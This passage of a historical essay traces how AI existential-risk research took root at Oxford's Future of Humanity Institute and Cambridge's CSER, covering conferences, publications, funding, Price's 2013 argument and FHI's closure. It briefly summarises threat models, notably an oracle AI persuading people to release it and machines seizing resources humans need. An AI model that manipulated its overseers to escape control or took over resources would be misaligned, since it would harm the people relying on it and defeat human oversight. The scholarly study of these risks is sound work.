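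The next meeting was entirely about AI. In December 2012, FHI hosted AGI-12, the fifth annual conference on artificial general intelligence, at St Anne's College, Oxford, where researchers gave technical talks on theory and on progress towards general AI. Bostrom and Müller added a second conference, AGI Impacts, on 10 and 11 December, and the Singularity Institute offered a prize. The call for papers, quoted in the LessWrong post *AGI impacts conference in Oxford in December*, describes AGI Impacts as the first conference on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence.

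According to the Logic List Mailing Archive, the keynote speakers for the two events were Bostrom, Margaret Boden, the roboticist David Hanson and Angelo Cangelosi, who studied how robots can learn as children do. Boden had been on the 2009 AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* lists some of the other talks. Armstrong examined failed predictions about AI, Miles Brundage spoke on the limits and risks of machine ethics, and Sandberg discussed the ethics of brain emulation. Carl Shulman asked whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones.

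The organisers wanted the people building general AI to hear about its dangers. In the University of Oxford's *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said that safety and ethics "cannot be sprinkled on later". The university advertised the conference under that title, which suggests that it was not embarrassed by the subject.

Müller brought PT-AI to St Antony's College in September 2013, with FHI as host. *CFP* (Müller 2013) listed eight invited speakers, including Dennett, Floridi, Selmer Bringsjord, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and Stuart Russell. Dennett, Floridi and Bringsjord all doubted that a singularity was coming. Russell, the keynote speaker, was one of the best-known AI researchers and later became one of the most prominent to warn of AI's dangers. So by 2013 philosophers could hear both the worry and the doubts from people with secure reputations.

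### How the talks became refereed papers

Müller arranged publication for each conference, so people who had not heard the talks could check the papers, cite them and assign them to students. The invited papers from Thessaloniki, including Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", filled an issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012. Springer published thirty other papers in a separate book. According to PT-AI, all of them had passed two stages of review, and the book is downloaded about 15,000 times a year.

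The organisers of AGI Impacts asked for abstracts by the end of August 2012 and promised a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2013. The issue appeared in 2014, and Müller's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), explained where the papers came from. Sandberg's talk on brain emulation became one of the articles. A Hungarian language technology group gave a talk on limiting the impact of general AI, and SZTAKI's *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013) announced that the talk would also appear in the journal. In 2016 Müller published the survey he had conducted with Bostrom in another collection, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*.

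The special issues addressed an old complaint that the subject's main texts had never been peer reviewed. But guest editors choose what to invite, and Müller edited the papers from a conference that he and Bostrom had organised. Both journals also specialised in the overlap between computing and the mind, so a moral philosopher or an epistemologist who read only the leading general journals would have missed this work.

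"Thinking Inside the Box", by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, appeared in *Minds and Machines* later in 2012. It is a good example of the Future of Humanity Institute's work at the time, and the institute lists it among its key papers on AI safety. The paper is about an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that affects the world only by answering questions. Because an oracle has no robots or weapons to command, it looks like an easy way to get the benefits of superintelligence without the danger. The paper considers how to make an oracle safe, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals.

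Even an oracle that only answers questions acts on the world through its answers. Suppose doctors ask it for a cure for a cancer, and it replies with four hundred steps for making a new compound. The doctors would have to trust the oracle unless they could check every step, in which case they would hardly need it. An oracle trying to escape could also use its answers to persuade people to release it, as Chalmers had feared of machines in a simulated world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted machine, but could still be dangerous.

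This is ordinary philosophical work, examining an attractive proposal to find the assumption that fails. But the argument depends on the machine having goals that its answers could serve. Eric Drexler, an engineer who joined FHI in 2011, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people often have little need for a machine with goals of its own and could instead use many separate systems, each providing a particular service. FHI published that report too, so its researchers did not all share Bostrom's picture of the danger.

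Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also studied competition between developers, which Chalmers had largely set aside. In "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 FHI report, they modelled several teams trying to build the same powerful machine, each able to move faster by taking fewer precautions. If the winner takes everything, a team that would rather be careful may hurry, because its care achieves nothing if a careless team finishes first.

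### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom opened the book with a fable. Some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build their nests. One bad-tempered sparrow thinks they should first learn to tame an owl, but the others set off to look for the egg. The fable puts Good's proviso about control in simple terms, but it doesn't show that the owl would be dangerous. Bostrom made that case with the arguments about goals he had published in 2012.

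The book became a bestseller. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and that Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom spoke about the dangers of future technologies at the United Nations. Most of the praise came from outside philosophy, though Parfit was said to have called the book a "work of importance". Some eminent philosophers remained unpersuaded, and Searle wrote a hostile review.

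It is also unclear whether the publicity did good. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) suggests that people like Altman might have been less aware of the power of general AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than one that takes over the world. Baum did not want to call Bostrom's forecast a mistake, since hardly any AI worth the name existed when Bostrom made it.

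### Toby Ord and effective altruism

Toby Ord, a computer scientist who had become a philosopher, was among Bostrom's first choices for FHI. In 2010 he wrote one of his early papers there with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, explaining why people should distrust very small estimates of risk. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports contains a serious mistake. If the real risk in those cases averages one in 10,000, the mistakes alone add a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Ord and his colleagues applied this reasoning to the claim that particle accelerators could not destroy the planet. It also applies to dismissing the danger of AI as almost impossible, since the dismissal can be no more reliable than the argument behind it.

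Ord was better known for his work on charity. He found that health programmes for poor people differ so much in cost-effectiveness that a badly chosen gift may do only 1 per cent of the good it could have done. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student, and they founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities. Effective altruism grew largely out of this work.

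Effective altruism began with global poverty, but its way of choosing causes also favoured large problems that few people were working on. FHI supplied the arguments that existential risk was such a problem, and the movement in turn influenced FHI to choose topics by how much difference its work would make. Ord also helped to organise AGI Impacts. The movement could give FHI little money while Bostrom was writing his book, but became its largest source of funds after 2017.

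### Who paid

Sandberg's history gives figures for the main sources of funding. The Martin School is the Oxford research school that James Martin endowed. Amlin is a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether insurers were all relying on the same faulty models.

| Source | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3m | 2006–2012 |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | £1.2m | 2012–2014 |
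| Private donor, for the same programme | £225,000 | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | before 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | $1.8m | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2m | after *Superintelligence* |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | 2018 |

The list may count the £225,000 twice, and it leaves out the European Union's grant for the enhancement project, but the decisive work clearly cost very little. The two Martin School grants together came to less than £300,000 a year. Both came from one man's gift to Oxford, so Bostrom did not have to persuade a committee of philosophers that superintelligence was a sensible use of public money. The book was already famous by the time the European Research Council awarded a grant, for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty.

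Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, gave more than five times as much in 2018 as the Martin School had given in nine years. The donation that funded the grant was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history, but FHI never spent much of it, because the faculty could process only a limited number of new appointments and then stopped them. Sandberg concluded that long-term money with few conditions is worth more to a new field than a large sum.

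### What the other philosophers at Oxford thought

FHI seems to have gained a place in the faculty without winning over most of its members. A don from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the faculty wanted widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. FHI eventually grew larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so even a sympathetic colleague might have wondered why it belonged there.

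This evidence is thin. The don was passing on an impression, Bowerman worked for FHI, and nobody appears to have asked the faculty's members what they thought of the arguments. Some of its best-known members were friendly. Bostrom and Sandberg had lodged in Parfit's house, and Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, had helped Bostrom learn of Martin's plans. The faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions and employed MacAskill. The institute was still open when Ough wrote his book, and he describes it as "more academically legible" than FHI.

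### The freeze and the closure

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Many researchers left over the next few years, and FHI's largest team, which studied the governance of AI, became an independent organisation in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

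In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg describes slow decisions and rigid rules, and recalls that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Former staff told Ough they believed the faculty had meant the freeze to stifle their work. Bostrom said the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

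The university has said very little in public about the closure. When Ough sent detailed questions, it replied with a short statement that gave no reason for the decision. The university said that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research, and that after such a review "the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute". It recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected other researchers at Oxford to continue the work.

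Several insiders put part of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's thinking but criticised him for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in those relations. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of the research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk.

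Bostrom's reputation was also damaged in January 2023, when he published a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. He apologised and called the email disgusting. The university suspended him during an investigation and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, it also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have caused it, though it may have left FHI with fewer defenders.

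None of these accounts mentions Oxford's philosophers objecting to FHI's subject, as one would expect if they had closed it because they thought the subject worthless. The freeze also stopped other work, including the expansion of a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. The announcement is some evidence that philosophers there wanted to study the future of AI, but not that they wanted to study catastrophe.

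Paperwork is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, because the Global Priorities Institute had worked under the same administration. A faculty that thought FHI's research indispensable might have put up with a difficult institute for longer. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the faculty valued this research less than FHI's admirers did. It is hardly any evidence about philosophers elsewhere, because they had no part in the decision.

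## Cambridge: how Price, Rees and Tallinn founded a centre

The plan for a centre at Cambridge began in the summer of 2011, when Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, happened to share a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Price was about to leave Sydney, where he directed the university's Centre for Time, to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. He had written books on time and truth, but none on AI. In an account published by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston group that works on existential risk, Price recalls that when he asked Tallinn what he was doing these days, Tallinn said he spent much of his effort getting people to take the danger of AI more seriously.

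Tallinn also told Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer, according to Price's New York Times article *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013). In a University of Cambridge press release two months earlier, Price had said that Tallinn thought an AI accident more likely to kill him than either disease, but only in his pessimistic moments. Each disease causes very roughly one in five deaths in rich countries, so even the milder version is startling. Both versions come from Price's memory of a conversation in a taxi, and he added that Tallinn was not always so pessimistic.

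Price had heard of the intelligence explosion, but before Tallinn he had never met anyone who worried about it so urgently, least of all someone so level-headed from the software business. Tallinn's career and commitment seem to have impressed Price more than any new argument.

Another academic, a physicist, was less impressed when Tallinn spoke on the same subject on 30 August at a conference on the foundations of physics in Copenhagen. The physicist responded the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). The physicist thought AI would take much longer to arrive than Tallinn expected, and couldn't see why human extinction should matter much if something more intelligent took over. When readers mentioned a machine that wants only paperclips, the physicist replied that an intelligent machine would see the benefits of diversity and so would not turn the Earth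 into a paperclip factory. The following year, Bostrom attacked a similar assumption, that intelligence brings good values with it.

### From the taxi to the announcement

Price already knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who was then master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and had been president of the Royal Society. Rees had warned in *Our Final Century* (2003) that our own technology might destroy us, though he wrote mostly about biotechnology. Price thought he could act as a catalyst between Rees and Tallinn, so he introduced them.

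Tallinn gave a public lecture in Cambridge on 1 February 2012. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) reports that he described a series of agents that have controlled the Earth's future, each of which created its successor, and suggested that machines might be next. He thought that general AI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program, and that perhaps 300 people in the world could create it. He did not know how probable this was, but argued that the danger deserved attention because the probability was above zero. This is a weak argument, because the probability of almost any disaster is above zero. However, his remark in the taxi suggests that he thought the probability was much higher, and Loveless's short report may not do the lecture justice.

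By that spring the three men were discussing a centre, partly to lend Cambridge's respectability to a neglected subject. In August Price and Tallinn wrote an article for the website The Conversation, *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), in which they asked whether people should treat AI as a suspicious package. They quoted Vernor Vinge's answer when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people: "Yes, but only briefly". They added that, unlike the contents of a package, the future of AI depends partly on what people do, so people may be able to make sure in advance that it isn't a bomb.

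The university announced the plan on 25 November. Its press release begins with Good's 1965 paper and repeats his claim that our survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine, but leaves out his proviso that the machine must be docile. The omission makes Good appear to be an optimist whose confidence later thinkers have begun to question.

Hui (2012) reported the news for the Associated Press in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*. Price told reporters that people tended to regard the concern as "flakey", but that dismissing it was dangerous when nobody knew how serious the risks were. He was worried about machines that are not malicious but "whose interests don't include us". In the press release he compared our position to that of gorillas, which people are driving to extinction without hostility, by controlling their environment in ways that suit us. Business Insider's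 *Cambridge University To Study Possibility That Technology Could Ultimately Destroy Human civilisation* repeated the comparison, so the point that harm does not require malice was in the popular press two years before Searle overlooked it in his review.

Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, listed robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. BioEdge's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement* teased the founders for having the pessimism of the satirical songwriter Tom Lehrer without the humour, but conceded that theirs could be the biggest question in bioethics. This coverage was fairly gentle for a subject the founders thought disreputable. But journalists enjoy stories about the end of the world, and their interest doesn't show what other academics thought.

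Cambridge now dates the centre's founding to November 2012. At the time, Hui called it a "proposed" centre that would open in 2013, and Coghlan called the initiative the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. At the end of January 2013, Price's article still described him as a co-founder of "the project to establish" the centre. So in November 2012 the founders had a name, a list of advisers and a good deal of publicity, but not yet a working research centre.

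### Price's argument of January 2013

Price's New York Times article rests on three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through a birth canal and runs on little energy, and it had to start from the animals that already existed.
2. This intelligence is nevertheless essential to us. It accounts for our success, and it is more or less who we are.
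3. Technology is likely to let us bypass the biological constraints, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

He compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, a peak where people have lived for hundreds of generations and from which they dominate the surrounding country. If technology changes the mountain's shape, or builds higher mountains elsewhere, we can't expect life to go on as usual.

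Some people object that nobody knows what intelligence is. Price advised them to think about what it does. People are much better than any other species at controlling their environment, so the question is whether machines might do this better still, and one can ask that without using the word "intelligence".

Price gave a similar answer to people who take comfort in a deep difference between minds and computers. Even if computers never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, he argued, they may still control the environment better than we do. His example was an automated furniture factory that works out how to increase its output enormously by taking over resources we need to survive. "Nobody expects an automated furniture factory to do philosophy," he wrote, and asked whether that made it any less dangerous.

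Price answered sceptics who pointed to AI's poor record by arguing that biology produces intelligence with the material inside our skulls, which we can inspect. If we come to understand how it does so, we will know how to do the same thing artificially, at least in principle. He also challenged sceptics to say how far machines could progress, and whether one could do what a fish or an early mammal does. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to name the next thing that biology does and no machine could do, and Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

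### How far the argument goes

The first proposition is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the highest possible, since the birth canal limits the size of a human brain but not of a computer. The second explains why we should care about losing our position. But neither shows that the change would be bad for us, and sceptics dispute the third proposition, the one that makes the change likely.

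The challenge about animals works well against anyone who thinks that human-level machines are impossible, but less well against someone who thinks that each stage is harder than the last. Such a sceptic can expect engineers to get stuck without being able to say where. Dreyfus had compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky. Price can answer that human-level intelligence is possible, because evolution produced it in us. But engineers may not be able to follow evolution's route, and Price admitted that working out how biology did it might be beyond us for the foreseeable future.

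His practical test of intelligence also raises a difficulty. He says our brains have hardly changed for many thousands of years, but we have recently become far better at controlling nature. Most of that improvement must therefore come from science, tools and cooperation. A machine with a better "brain" would not automatically have these. It might acquire them quickly by reading what people have written and using equipment that people have connected it to, but then the danger depends partly on how much access we give it. The same is true of the furniture factory and the program that ran the reservoir.

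To conclude that a catastrophe was probable, Price would have needed to estimate the chance of at least three things: that people build such machines in the period that concerns us, that the machines' goals conflict with our survival, and that nobody manages to stop them. If each has an even chance, given the ones before it, the risk is one in eight. If each has a one-in-five chance, the risk is less than 1 per cent. Price argued for the first, gave an example of the second, and wrote almost nothing about the third.

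Price thought concern was justified because he had no compelling reason to be confident that we would come through in reasonable shape. He did not claim to have shown that a catastrophe was probable, and he wrote that he had not seen a strong case for being quite as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. Tallinn compared thinking about the problem to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even if an accident is unlikely, and even though seat belts occasionally make things worse. This is a reasonable defence of a small research centre, but justifying a very expensive precaution would require knowing much more about the odds.

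Four or five years after the announcement, Price was interviewed for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which by then was funding the centre. He called the existential risks this century from AI and from synthetic biology "certainly non negligible", and his rough guess for each was between nought and 10 per cent. A range that includes nought doesn't quite fit "non negligible", but Price stressed that he was a philosopher and had got most of his estimate from talking to people who knew more. He also thought that AI researchers were nowhere near general AI, and said that Margaret Boden was a great supporter of the centre while doubting that general AI would arrive even in the next century.

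People who had followed the subject for years learned little from the article. A member of the online forum LessWrong wrote in *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* that it contained nothing they had not already read on the forum, but was glad the subject was getting more mainstream attention. Good, Bostrom and Chalmers had indeed made most of the points before. But the New York Times had many more readers than the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and they were now hearing these points from the holder of a well-known chair of philosophy.

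### What the founders brought, and how the centre differed from FHI

Tallinn supplied the first money as well as the worry about AI. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts his initial contribution at close to $200,000. CSER then announced further donations from Matt Wage, an effective altruist who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. Rees brought scientific standing and long experience of warning about other technologies. Price had a professorship and was willing to organise. He called himself an "enabler" and his work "academic engineering", by which he meant helping to create the research communities the problem would need.

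FHI had begun differently. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence for years before he founded it, and its work on AI grew largely out of his own questions. FHI was also much larger at first. *Apocalypse Soon*, published in The New Republic in 2014, counted 18 full-time research staff there. At Cambridge, all the research staff whom the university later credited with the centre's influence started in April 2015 or later, except Price and the economist Partha Dasgupta, an emeritus professor. That list may omit people who left early, but the founders' first funds could not have paid many salaries for long.

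The two institutes were not rivals. Bostrom advised the Cambridge centre, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, became its executive director.

CSER also covered a wider range of dangers. In 2013 Price limited "existential risk" to catastrophes that are our own fault, because he thought asteroids and volcanoes were better studied and probably less dangerous. That still included engineered diseases, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI, and the centre's researchers later added the loss of biodiversity. Price also did not want a sharp line between existential and merely catastrophic risks, because it would divide people who ought to be working together. This breadth probably made the centre easier for the university's many scientists to accept. One Cambridge zoologist told Price that AI risk seemed comparatively far-fetched, but that he was very worried about designer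 bacteria. However, the centre had to divide its attention between AI and the other dangers.

### The first large grants

The centre got its first big project in 2015, when the Templeton World Charity Foundation agreed to fund *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers and the time of more senior people. The five worked on subjects such as decision theory for AI, responsible innovation, and "horizon scanning", the systematic search for early signs of new dangers. Other funders paid for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that traditional funders would not easily have supported work that crossed so many disciplines. FHI had met the same difficulty ten years earlier, which lends his view some support, though he was speaking in a series made for the foundation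 and could be expected to praise it.

In December 2015, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, granted £10 million over ten years for a new centre on the long-term opportunities and challenges of AI (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*). This was about 75 times what Tallinn had first put into CSER. Price was to lead the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge expert on machine learning. The centre had branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

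The new centre was a spin-off from CSER, but it had a broader purpose, which Price explained by comparing AI in general with a self-driving car. We want the car to take us safely from A to B. We want AI to be safe too, but "we don't know where B is". The centre's philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists would therefore study which futures are possible and desirable, as well as how to avoid disaster. When people asked how anyone could study the future of intelligence without knowing what intelligence is, Price repeated his answer from 2013.

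The Leverhulme grant is better evidence of academic acceptance than the earlier gifts, because it came from an established research funder rather than from someone already convinced of the danger. At £1 million a year, it was also more than three times what the Martin School had given FHI, though it had to support work at four universities. But a committee could approve it without believing that machines might destroy humanity, since CSER's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence would also study the benefits of AI and its short-term problems. The centre's name also described a subject that hardly anybody would have thought disreputable in 2015.

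### What Cambridge claimed in 2021, and the centre today

British universities periodically submit case studies of how their research has affected the world, and the results influence how much public money they get. For the 2021 exercise, the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* described CSER's influence. It counted two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops and more than 60 visitors. It also claimed that CSER had:

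- created a parliamentary group for future generations, and advised on a draft bill on the same subject
- significantly influenced the European Commission's 2020 policy paper on AI
- helped to change how AI companies decide what to publish.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that CSER wrote with FHI and others, suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks before publishing their results. In early 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results, which the university described as "in accordance with the CSER recommendation".

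Cambridge was assessing itself and had a strong incentive to present the centre's influence favourably. The claim about Parliament is the best supported, because the group's coordinator said the group would not exist without CSER's research. The claim about OpenAI is weaker. The delay came after the report and was consistent with its advice, but the university cited a testimonial from another organisation, the Partnership on AI, and none from OpenAI.

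The university entered the case study under philosophy, and attributed all the influence it described to research by CSER's philosophers. Less than nine years after the founders worried about looking flakey, Cambridge was presenting work on existential risk as an achievement of its philosophers. But of the six publications listed as the basis for this influence, only *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is mainly about AI, and it is about people who misuse AI. Another prominent example of influence was Dasgupta's work with the Vatican on climate change. The case study is good evidence that a philosophy faculty had accepted existential risk as a subject, but much weaker evidence that it had accepted Good's problem of control.

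Price stepped down as academic director of the Leverhulme Centre in 2021 and is now an emeritus professor at Cambridge and Bonn. Both centres he helped to found were still open in 2026, two years after FHI closed. They belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with a third centre that aims to develop AI to benefit people. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, is a professor of international and global history, according to the institute's *People* page. The institute describes CSER's subject as risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, whatever their cause.
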